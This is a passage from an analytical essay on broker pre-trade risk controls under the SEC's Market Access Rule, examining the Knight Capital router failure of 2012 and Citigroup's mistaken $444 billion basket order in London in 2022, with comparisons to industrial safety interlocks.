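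A broker must reject any order that fails one of these checks. Some firms had asked whether they could instead send the order and immediately try to cancel it, or scramble it so that the exchange could not process it. Neither is acceptable, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which give the views of the agency's staff and are not rules. An order might trade before its cancellation arrived, and a scrambled order might cause trouble at the exchange. In the control engineers' terms, a broker's check may disable an action but may not force one. The check cannot correct the fund's price, and the rule does not require the broker to sell the fund's shares to reduce what the fund owes.

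The same staff answers allow manual checks only if the whole trade is manual, such as when a broker on the exchange floor takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and executes it in person. If an electronic system handles any part of the trade, the checks must be automatic.

### Counting orders that have not traded

A customer may trade in several markets at once, and a check at one market cannot include orders sent to the others. The SEC therefore lets a broker divide a customer's credit limit among the markets. If the limit is $1 million and the customer has access to five markets, the broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each. If the broker applied the full $1 million at each market, the customer could place orders totaling $5 million.

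Dividing the limit makes it less flexible. The broker has to assume that the customer has used its whole allowance in every other market, so it may not raise the limit in one market even if the customer is inactive in another. A fund that wanted to buy $300,000 of shares in one market and nothing elsewhere would be stopped at $200,000, even though it was far below its overall limit. A broker can avoid this problem by sending every order through one central check.

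Brokers also have to count an order toward the customer's limit when it enters the market, not when it trades. Goldman Sachs had suggested counting only completed trades, then blocking new orders and cancelling open ones once the customer exceeded the limit. The SEC rejected this because a customer can build up a large exposure very quickly while its orders are still open.

It did accept that some trading strategies predictably complete only a small share of their orders. For these, a broker may discount open orders according to the likelihood that they will trade. The SEC did not prescribe a formula, but a simple version would be:

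E = X + pO

Here E is the exposure that counts towards the limit, X is the value of completed trades, O is the value of open orders, and p is the share of open orders that the broker's model predicts will trade. When p is 1, every open order counts in full.

Suppose the fund has completed no trades, its limit is $1 million and p is 0.05. It may then have $20 million of open orders. If a sudden price move causes 20% of them to trade, its exposure is $4 million, four times its limit. If all of them trade, its exposure is $20 million.

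The weakness resembles that of two interlock channels that can fail from the same cause. One sharp fall in prices can fill many buy orders at once, even if each was unlikely to trade on an ordinary day. The SEC told brokers to monitor the accuracy of their models and adjust them, but months of accurate predictions in a calm market would be little evidence that a model will be accurate in a crash.

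Discounting also gives a faulty program more time. With p at 0.05, each of its $6,000 orders counts as $300, so the $1 million limit stops it after 3,333 orders, or about three seconds. By then the program has sent almost $20 million of orders, which is 20 times as much as without the discount but still far less than $720 million.

The credit limit covers only part of what a customer may owe. According to SEC staff, the broker has to count only securities orders sent to an exchange or alternative trading system. The broker should consider the customer's trading in futures, swaps and other markets when setting the limit, but those orders do not count toward it.

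### Direct and exclusive control

The rule puts the checks under the broker's direct and exclusive control because, in the SEC's view, a customer that could adjust the checks on its own orders would be policing itself. The broker's staff must be able to watch the checks in real time, and only the broker may decide to change them.

A broker may use software that an independent company or an exchange designs, maintains and keeps on its own premises. The vendor may change a setting if the broker requests that particular change, but it may not act on standing instructions. The broker also has to investigate whether the software works and cannot just rely on the vendor's assurance, even if the vendor is an exchange.

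The vendor must also be independent of the customer. The SEC said it would look at the substance of their relationship, so a separate company with important business ties to the customer might not qualify. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that customers' own technology can be just as effective. The SEC agreed that some customers have good technology, but still barred brokers from relying on it. Customers may run stricter checks of their own, as long as the broker's checks remain in place.

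The American Bar Association's committee said that many brokers belong to large financial groups, where a central team manages risk for the whole group. It objected that such a group might understand its total risk less well if only the broker could control its checks. The SEC's staff later said that a broker may use additional checks outside its exclusive control, which would give such a team some role. But the broker must control the required checks itself, and may not give that control to an affiliated broker that trades through it.

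The one exception is that a broker may assign control of certain regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker, if that customer knows more about the people placing the orders. For example, a small broker might combine its clients' orders in one account and send them through a larger broker. The small broker can see when a client is buying from itself to create a false impression of activity, but the larger broker may not be able to.

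The two firms need a written contract, and the larger one must investigate the smaller one beforehand, review its work regularly and remain responsible for the result. The larger firm cannot assign the financial checks, such as credit limits, to the smaller one. The SEC's staff added that the exception does not apply when the smaller broker is trading for its own account.

Exclusive control prevents customers from loosening the checks, but the broker can still loosen them. After a credit limit has blocked an order, the broker may raise the limit if that is appropriate, provided it follows its supervisory procedures and records the reason. Raising the limit is sometimes right, for example when the customer has deposited more money. But brokers earn fees from customers' trades, so they also have an incentive to raise limits when they shouldn't.

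To guard against this, the rule requires the broker to review its market-access business under written procedures at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the checks comply with the rule and that the review took place. Several firms objected that chief executives are rarely experts in such systems, or that they already had to sign similar certificates. The SEC insisted that the chief executive certify because it wanted senior managers to take responsibility, but it allowed the broker to combine several certificates in one document.

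The SEC expected the certification to take about five hours of the chief executive's time a year. The certificate covers the required checks and procedures but does not mention the separate paragraph on exclusive control. It makes one person answerable without showing that the protection works, as does the signature that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers requires when a company replaces a relief valve.

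### How far "regulatory requirements" extend

The financial checks compare an order with a price, a quantity or a sum of money. The regulatory half of the rule is much broader and requires brokers to have controls and procedures designed to ensure compliance with "all regulatory requirements", which means all federal securities laws, regulations, and exchange and FINRA rules that apply in connection with market access.

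SIFMA feared that this wording could require brokers to block manipulative orders or orders based on inside information. A purchase by someone with inside information looks like any other purchase, and SIFMA argued that brokers can detect insider trading only after the information becomes public. Manipulation usually appears as a pattern over many trades, perhaps in several markets, and one broker may see only some of those trades. SIFMA asked the SEC to exclude offences that depend on a customer's intent and duties only loosely related to market access, such as rules on how much customers may borrow.

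The SEC replied that it was referring to existing duties and did not intend to "substantively expand" them. It said surveillance for fraud and manipulation could happen after the trade and did not have to be immediate, although surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades at once. Brokers would not have to reconsider unrelated procedures, such as how they deliver account statements.

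This answered SIFMA's concern about timing, but the SEC expressly included in the rule a duty to monitor for manipulation after trades. SIFMA had also wanted the SEC to confirm that the rule did not require monitoring for insider trading. Instead, the SEC listed insider trading surveillance among the tasks that a broker could assign to another broker, which implies that the rule covers it.

The SEC claimed that the Market Access Rule did not expand brokers' duties, which is true in the sense that it made no new kind of trading illegal. But the rule did create a separate duty to have controls that ensure compliance with the older rules, and a broker's chief executive has to certify those controls. A broker with poor surveillance could therefore break both the Market Access Rule and the rule that already required the surveillance.

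The list of requirements can also grow without any change to Rule 15c3-5. The SEC noted that its content would "adjust over time" as laws and regulations changed. For example, if an exchange introduces a new kind of order with its own conditions, brokers that use it must check those conditions. Such checks can be added without the hazard analysis that a new interlock function requires.

People handle much of this open-ended part, however. They study trades afterwards to answer most questions about intent or patterns of behaviour. The automatic gate handles questions a computer can answer before an order enters the market, such as whether trading has been halted. The gate can therefore remain fairly simple even though the broker's overall duties are very broad.

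The American Bar Association's committee had a different objection to the rule's scope. The SEC had justified the rule mainly by the dangers of sponsored access, but it applied to almost every order a broker sent to an exchange, including those that ordinary investors placed by telephone. The committee thought the SEC had not shown that the extra coverage was worth its cost.

The SEC answered that mistakes and breached credit limits can occur however an order reaches the market, and that many brokers already had most of the necessary checks. Its examples support the broader coverage. Mizuho's loss came from a trader's typing error, not from a customer with naked access, and Knight Capital's own software caused its losses in 2012.

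### Orders added and orders exempted

The SEC received 47 comment letters on its proposal and adopted the rule with only a few changes. *A Return to Modesty*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists four. Two let brokers discount open orders and assign some regulatory checks to other brokers, and the other two changed which orders the rule covered.

Under the proposed rule, a hedge fund's orders could have entered an alternative trading system without passing through any broker's checks. Members of an exchange must be brokers, but a hedge fund may subscribe directly to an alternative trading system. Nine commenters discussed this problem, and none asked the SEC to leave such orders outside the rule. The SEC made the broker that runs the system responsible for checking them. This added an estimated 80 firms to the 1,295 the SEC had already expected the rule to cover.

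The final rule also exempted some routing brokers from most of the checks. An exchange may have to send an order to another market that offers a better price, and it uses a routing broker to do so. The order has just passed one broker's checks, so a second full set would add delay and cost for little benefit. The routing broker may also know too little about the customer to apply a credit limit.

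The exemption for routing brokers is narrow. They must still block duplicate orders and orders with mistaken prices or sizes, since their own software could create such errors. They lose the exemption if they do more than help a market meet its duty to respect better prices elsewhere, such as sending orders to destinations that customers have chosen. The SEC reasoned that more complex routing may involve new decisions, which need the full set of checks.

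Some commenters wanted exchanges to run some of the checks, because an exchange can apply the same price check to everyone and already knows when it has halted trading. The SEC left the main responsibility with brokers but let them use tools that exchanges provide. Leaving responsibility with brokers makes sense for credit limits in particular, because an exchange normally sees only the orders sent to its own market.

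### What "reasonably designed" leaves open

The rule requires checks that are "reasonably designed" to prevent the harm, but leaves each broker to decide how large a credit limit may be, how far a price may depart from the market and how many identical orders are too many. The SEC argued, rightly, that a broker for ordinary investors and a broker for high-frequency traders need different limits. It also described the required financial checks as a minimum, so brokers may add others.

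The SEC's staff limited this freedom somewhat by saying that a broker should be able to explain why it chose a particular credit limit, how that limit meaningfully reduces its exposure and how it makes sure the limit remains suitable. The explanation matters because the same software can enforce a limit of $1 million or $1 billion, and the larger limit would almost never block a small fund's orders.

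Like the Market Access Rule, IEC 61511 lets a company decide how much risk to accept, but it then requires the company to achieve a corresponding average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg). The Market Access Rule does not limit how often a check may fail or how many legitimate orders it may reject.

Without such figures, regulators have to judge a broker's checks largely by the broker's reasons for choosing them. The American Bar Association's committee feared that regulators would instead judge by results, and treat any serious mistake as proof that the checks were unreasonable. SIFMA likewise asked the SEC not to regard every trading error as a violation. But if regulators judge by reasons, a broker can defend almost any limit with a plausible memo, especially if nothing has gone wrong yet.

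The SEC and some commenters also disagreed about how much the rule would cost brokers. The SEC thought most brokers were close to compliance and estimated an average initial cost of about $83,000 per broker. Three commenters estimated that technology alone would cost from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that few brokers would have much higher costs.

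Brokers were supposed to comply by 14 July 2011. In April of that year, SIFMA (2011) asked for more time to build the credit and capital checks the rule required. It and two other industry groups told the SEC that many brokers did not yet have checks of this kind, and that bond trading generally lacked pre-trade checks. The groups had an interest in delay, but the SEC accepted that such checks might not be widespread. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, issued in June 2011, postponed the credit and capital checks for all securities, and the whole rule for bonds, until 30 November 2011.

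## Knight Capital 2012: checks that did not cover the orders that mattered

On 1 August 2012, eight months after the last of these deadlines, a software fault at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, much of it for brokers that served ordinary investors. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

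### The server that missed an update

Knight's order router, SMARS, took a "parent" order from another part of the firm's system and sent one or more "child" orders to wherever shares were available. For a parent order of 500 shares, it might send five child orders of 100.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing its router for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. Programmers wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never removed from its servers. They also reused a yes-or-no flag on orders. Setting it to "yes" had previously started Power Peg and would now start the new code.

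Power Peg no longer worked properly. It originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg afterwards.

From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, so nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

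### Forty-five minutes

The first signs of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when orders for early trading caused one of Knight's systems to start sending automatic emails, 97 in all, to a group of staff. The emails mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

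Flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. Without its count, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded them as complete, but the router did not receive that information.

Knight turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

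The New York Stock Exchange told Knight about the error soon after it began, according to The Trade's *Tweaks required to US rulebook to prevent Knight sequel*. But Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technologists looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse because flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too.

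Safeguards elsewhere in the market helped only a little. Circuit breakers paused trading in some stocks, but they did not apply during the first 15 minutes of the day. The Industry Working Group, made up of exchanges, regulators and trading firms, observed in *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012) that prices had not moved far enough overall for these safeguards to stop the trading in time. Trades in only six stocks qualified for cancellation.

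Knight first put its loss at $440 million and later raised it to $461.1 million, as The Trade's *Knight Capital’s algo trading unit rebounds after loss* (2012) reported. That is about $10 million per minute of the incident. Within a week the firm needed new money to survive, and Knight Capital Group (2012) announced a $400 million rescue by outside investors. Knight merged with GETCO, another trading firm, the following July.

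### Checks in front of the fault

Knight checked for mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders internally, but all of these checks came before the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so the checks correctly let them through, and the error arose afterwards.

A check can stop only errors that arise before an order reaches it, and any software between the last check and the exchange can create orders that no check examines. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for lacking an adequate check "immediately prior to" the point where the router sent orders to the market.

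Placing checks at the last point before the market would not have been enough, because many common checks would have passed these orders even there. The average trade was for about 100 shares, far below any sensible limit on the size of a single order. The router had a price check, which capped an order's price at 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, such as the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have let through any number of orders close to the market price.

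The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It did not give a formula, but for a parent order of Q shares, the check could allow a new child order of n shares only if:

F + O + n ≤ Q

Here F is the number of shares already traded for that parent and O is the number in open child orders. Suppose the parent is for 500 shares, 300 have traded and 100 are in an open order. A new child order for 100 brings the total to 500, so it passes. Once all 500 shares have traded, the check rejects every later child order. The check would have stopped Power Peg at the first surplus order for each parent.

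The check would need its own count of completed trades. If it relied on the same count as Power Peg, the mistake that cut Power Peg off from that count would also disable the check, much as one stuck gauge kept several alarms from sounding at Buncefield.

### Limits that could not stop an order

A limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders even if no one knew what was wrong with the router. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these limits did not count orders that had not yet traded. It had no firm-wide capital limit that would automatically block orders.

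The unwanted trades accumulated in an account called the 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions therefore grew to $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and short sales, more than 3,000 times the limit.

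When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing in PMON, a monitoring tool that showed trades only after they had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Because the 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was producing the growing positions.

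Knight knew how to build an automatic stop. One of its trading groups had strategies that shut themselves down when they exceeded profit and loss limits.

### What the reviews left out

The Market Access Rule requires regular reviews partly to find gaps like these. Before the first deadline in July 2011, Knight's compliance department discussed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and concluded that the controls satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order.

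Later reviews had the same gaps. Reviewers also spent much of their time correcting the firm's written description of its controls. Until July 2012, that description left out a trading desk that had recently made several erroneous trades. A review that starts from a list of existing checks, like a proof test on an interlock, is unlikely to find a missing check, though it can find a broken one.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider more broadly whether it could stop mistaken orders regardless of which system sent them or why. The SEC criticised Knight for making only changes that would keep the same problem from recurring.

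In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The wording was a drafting error and had no effect on what the router could do. The chief executive believed that the certificate confirmed compliance.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, how it responded to incidents, and whether its firm-wide capital limits automatically blocked orders. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk to Knight's own money had already given it a much stronger incentive to install these checks than the penalty did.

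### A rule already in force

The whole Market Access Rule had been in force for eight months before the Knight incident, though some accounts wrongly say that the incident prompted it. In testimony to Congress six weeks before the incident, Knight's chief executive listed "sponsored access rules" among the SEC's "careful, measured" responses to the sudden fall in share prices of May 2010 (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*).

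The confusion may come from a different rule. Two days after the incident, Mary Schapiro, then SEC chair, asked staff to speed up a proposal on the reliability of exchanges' own computer systems. Bloomberg's *Knight Losses Spur Tighter Automated Trading Rules* (2012) covered the proposal as a response to Knight. Knight was also the first broker the SEC itself charged under the Market Access Rule, although Nasdaq had brought a case under it in December 2011.

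The rule clearly covered what went wrong. When it adopted the rule, the SEC wrote that brokers' checks should detect malfunctions in automated trading and block the resulting orders, either one by one or "over a short period of time". Its example, a program that repeats small orders for two minutes, fairly closely described Power Peg. Knight had no adequate check for such a program at the router, and it lacked the automatic capital limit that the rule required. This is remit erosion through exclusion, because Knight's working checks left out router orders that the rule covered.

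Some of the charges fit the rule less well. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* observed that the findings about installing and testing software resembled Regulation SCI, the rule on exchanges' systems, which was then only a proposal. A second technician reviewing the installation could well have prevented the incident, but such a review is not a check on orders. The SEC based these charges on a general requirement to manage the "financial, regulatory, and other risks" of market access. Read this way, the requirement makes brokers responsible for the software that produces orders as well as the checks on those orders.

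### Whether tighter checks would have stopped good orders

Comparing the router's output with its input would have stopped Power Peg with little risk of blocking legitimate trading, since a router that works correctly never trades more shares than the parent order requests. The main drawback would be delay. If a child order counts as open until an exchange confirms its cancellation, the router may have to wait briefly before it sends a replacement.

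Limits on total trading are harder to set. In 2011 Knight averaged about 4 million trades and 4 billion shares a day, according to Joyce, and on busy days it could make more than 10 million trades. The faulty router added roughly an ordinary day's trades but only a tenth of an ordinary day's shares, so a daily cap high enough for busy days would not have stopped it.

A per-minute cap would have had a better chance of stopping the unwanted trades. The router made about 89,000 of them a minute, while 10 million trades over a six-and-a-half-hour trading day average about 26,000 a minute. Trading is usually heavier just after the opening, so the cap would have had to be somewhat higher than 26,000.

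Unwanted positions were a clearer sign of trouble than volume. The Industry Working Group proposed that exchanges track each firm's net position in every stock and add up the sizes, whether the firm had bought or sold:

E = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|

Each x is the value of the firm's net position in one stock, so buying and then selling the same shares adds little to E, however much the firm trades. Purchases of one stock do not cancel short sales of another. Knight's total was $6.65 billion by this measure, but would have been $0.35 billion if its long and short positions had offset each other.

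Such a limit could have been high and still prevented most of the loss. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. A $100 million limit, 50 times the 33 Account's limit, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

Under the group's proposal, an exchange would alert a firm as it approached its limit, and the firm could raise the limit if it had a good reason. If the firm exceeded the limit, the exchange would shut down that trading session until an authorised person at the firm confirmed that trading could resume. The group meant this as a backstop to brokers' own checks. It would act only after trades had happened, and each exchange would measure only trading on its own market.

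A limit also blocks more legitimate trading when it shuts down more of a firm's systems. Stopping all of Knight's orders would have interrupted its customers' trading and kept the firm from selling its unwanted shares. Shutting down only the router would have been much less disruptive, because the router accounted for only about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, compared with 10% for the whole firm. To shut down the router alone automatically, Knight would have had to record which system produced each position, which was not easy with the 33 Account.

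At an SEC meeting in October 2012, industry experts supported "kill switches" that would halt a malfunctioning firm's trading. They wanted several layers and thresholds to keep a switch from acting at the wrong time, according to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, while SEC Chairman Mary Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better. The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012) reported that Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, warned that automatic switches could do more harm than manual ones because their software can malfunction too.

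Steinberg's warning is strongest for a switch that halts an entire firm. For a single router, Knight's experience supports an automatic stop, since its staff took 45 minutes to end the trading by hand and made the fault worse in the process. A false alarm would have interrupted the router's ordinary business for a few minutes, and that business was probably worth far less than the $10 million a minute Knight lost in the incident.

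## Citigroup 2022: warnings a trader could override

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Unlike the harmful orders at Knight, which never went through its checks for mistakes, this order went through several checks. The trader clicked past every warning that could be overridden. Citi sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, while share prices fell across Europe.

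Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) agree on nearly all the facts.

### The right number in the wrong box

That morning, a bank holiday in Britain, a client asked to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of Citi's resulting risk, the trader planned to start by selling $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single instruction covering many stocks.

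Citi's order-entry system, PTE, let traders enter a basket's size either in dollars or in units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so PTE created a basket of 349 stocks worth more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

A coincidence then hid the mistake. The trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's last closing price. The price feed was unavailable, so PTE used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

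Missing market data also spoiled the warning that the basket exceeded a $100 million limit on total value. Instead of giving the total, the message read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up therefore failed together, like two interlock channels with a common cause of failure.

### 711 warnings, 18 of them visible

PTE had two kinds of block. A hard block cancelled an order, and no trader could override it. A soft block stopped an order until the trader chose to continue. The main limits for orders that traders sent to Citi's trading algorithms were:

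| What PTE measured | Soft block | Hard block |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order in one stock | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Order in one stock, as a share of its average daily volume | 30% | None |
| Total value of the basket | $100 million | None |

There was also a hard block on orders for more than 200 million shares in one stock.

Soft blocks are for orders that are unusual but may be correct, and hard blocks are for orders that no trader should need to send. The client's trade that morning was worth more than $1 billion, so a hard limit of $100 million on every basket could easily have stopped legitimate trades.

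At 08:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings. According to the PRA, 65 came from hard blocks and 646 from soft ones. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so the trader would have needed 40 screens to read them all, and the message about the basket's total value was at the bottom. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without scrolling down.

The hard blocks cancelled the orders in 58 stocks, worth $248 billion, and PTE kept the orders in the other 291. This was a poor way to treat a basket, because without its largest orders it no longer matched the index the trader wanted to sell. Hard blocks on 58 of the 349 stocks were also strong evidence that the whole instruction was wrong, but PTE checked each order separately.

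A second, final window showed the number of remaining orders and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The regulators rightly criticised the long list of warnings, but this window was short and its figure was correct, so a shorter list might not have prevented the accident.

### What happened to the $444 billion

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, a system that splits large orders into small ones. The trader had chosen a strategy that spreads sales over the day in line with each stock's usual trading volume. CitiSmart did not accept seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. Once trading began, four automatic checks suspended 242 more. Most of the suspension alerts concerned the rate of messages rather than the size of the orders, so a check meant for a different problem seems to have caught much of the trader's error.

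| What happened | Stocks | Value | Share of the mistaken basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion | 55.9% |
| Not accepted by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion | 1.6% |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion | 36.7% |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion | 5.5% |
| Sold | 283 | $1.4 billion | 0.3% |

(Citi sold some shares in nearly all the stocks that reached the algorithm, so the last row overlaps with the two above it in the count of stocks.)

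Citi's controls blocked $255 billion, or 57%, of the mistaken basket and let the other $189 billion through to the algorithm. The amount sold was only 0.3% of the basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

That percentage was small partly because the trading strategy was slow. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received. It was designed to get a good average price, not to limit mistakes, and a faster strategy could have sold far more in the same time.

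Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. Nordot's *German financial regulator hits Citigroup with fine over trade error* describes a five-minute sell-off in Stockholm and chaos on exchanges from Paris to Warsaw. The British regulators say only that the falls "coincided" with Citi's sales, but the timing suggests the sales were a major cause. Citi lost $48 million.

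### The limit New York already had

A hard limit on a basket's total value would have cancelled the entire mistaken basket. Citi's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013. In 2022 it was set at $4 billion, and the mistaken basket was 111 times as large. Citi did not add the limit to London's version of PTE until 13 May 2022, 11 days after the accident.

The $2 billion limit on each stock did not effectively limit the whole basket, because a basket of 349 stocks could in theory contain $698 billion of orders without any of them exceeding it. The limit was also very loose, at roughly 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which would have been about $166,000. Citi cut the limit to $250 million three days after the accident, but a basket of 349 stocks could still reach $87 billion.

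Citi also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders that traders sent directly to markets, not to those sent through the algorithms. The FCA found that the block would have cancelled every order in the basket had it applied. Like the brokers FINRA criticised for excluding certain order types, Citi had a suitable check but did not apply it to all the orders it should have.

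Under another check, CitiSmart suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The increase was reasonable, but unlike a bypass permit at a chemical plant, it had no expiry date, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the check suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

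The PRA found that this was part of a wider problem with how Citi controlled its limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit in another Citi system without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the traders could alter a check on their own activity.

In January 2021 Citi's technology staff switched off a redundant check in its order router, and a software bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. Four months later the router generated more than a million orders in a single stock before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citi's monitoring staff did because, as with the switch at Buncefield, there was no sign that the check was disabled.

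### Thirty-four minutes to an email

Citi also had staff monitoring its trading in real time. The team responsible for this desk's algorithmic orders was on scheduled leave and had been one person short for a year. At 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared, it handed over monitoring to a desk that normally covered clients' orders.

In the first six seconds of trading, CitiSmart produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The covering desk did not pass them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and they called other desks and searched the news to find the cause.

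A second team watched for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the team should have received. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 34 minutes after trading began and 20 minutes after it ended. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07, when they noticed a large and rapidly growing short position in European shares while checking that a colleague had recorded the client's trade. It took several attempts to cancel the basket, which stopped trading at 09:10:30. Those three and a half minutes were about a quarter of the time the basket was trading.

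### What the British and European rules required

The US Market Access Rule requires brokers to have reasonably designed checks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, is more prescriptive. It requires firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and number of shares of each order and the number of messages they send. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. At that limit the system must switch off until a designated person restarts it, a control close to what Knight needed in 2012.

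The regulation also requires a firm to be able to cancel all its open orders immediately. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor trading. Alerts must appear within five seconds, but the staff who receive them only have to respond "in a timely manner". Citi's computers produced the first alerts in about five seconds.

A firm may override its checks to send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it. The US rule leaves the procedure for such exceptions largely to the broker.

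However, the regulation does not set the limits. It requires firms to block orders of "uncommonly large" value without defining the term, and it does not mention baskets. Even with this more detailed rule, the British regulators had to judge whether $2 billion was too high. They therefore relied on broader rules requiring appropriate limits and systems that prevent mistaken orders. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, notes that the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its rules on algorithmic trading.

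The FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires exchanges to check the price and size of orders. These checks could do little here because CitiSmart had split the basket into small pieces before any exchange received it.

After the crash, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reviewed firms' checks across the EU and found that practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that a block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well. It also recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, and that several soft blocks together should alert monitoring staff. The briefing is not binding, even in the EU.

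### Whether traders should be able to override

A firm with only hard blocks would have to choose between limits low enough to catch most mistakes and limits high enough for its largest clients. Soft blocks let it question a $200 million basket without refusing it. They also let trading continue when bad data triggers a warning, which happened often at Citi.

People who see frequent false warnings learn to ignore warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. Suppose a trader sees ten pop-ups a day and makes one serious mistake every four years. Over those four years, the trader will see about 10,000 pop-ups and be right to dismiss all but one of them unread. Reading each one for a minute would take about 167 hours. That would be worthwhile for the firm if it prevented a $48 million loss, but the trader has to do the reading while prices move.

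Citi had some evidence of this problem before 2022. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that managers in Europe were not monitoring whether traders' overrides in PTE were appropriate, and warned that mistaken orders could disrupt the market. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often received it because of problems with market data and price limits. Neither regulator reports how many warnings traders saw or how many they overrode correctly, so the notices don't show how often dismissing a warning was a mistake.

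Requiring a second person to approve every override might not solve the problem, because that person would also see mostly false warnings. The covering desk did not act on 284 alerts on 2 May. A second approval is more likely to work if few orders need it.

Asking the trader to enter the basket's value in dollars again might have worked better. The trader would presumably have typed 58 million, and PTE could have compared that with the $196 billion it was about to send. If PTE had asked for the number of units again, the trader would probably have repeated the mistake.

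### A partial success

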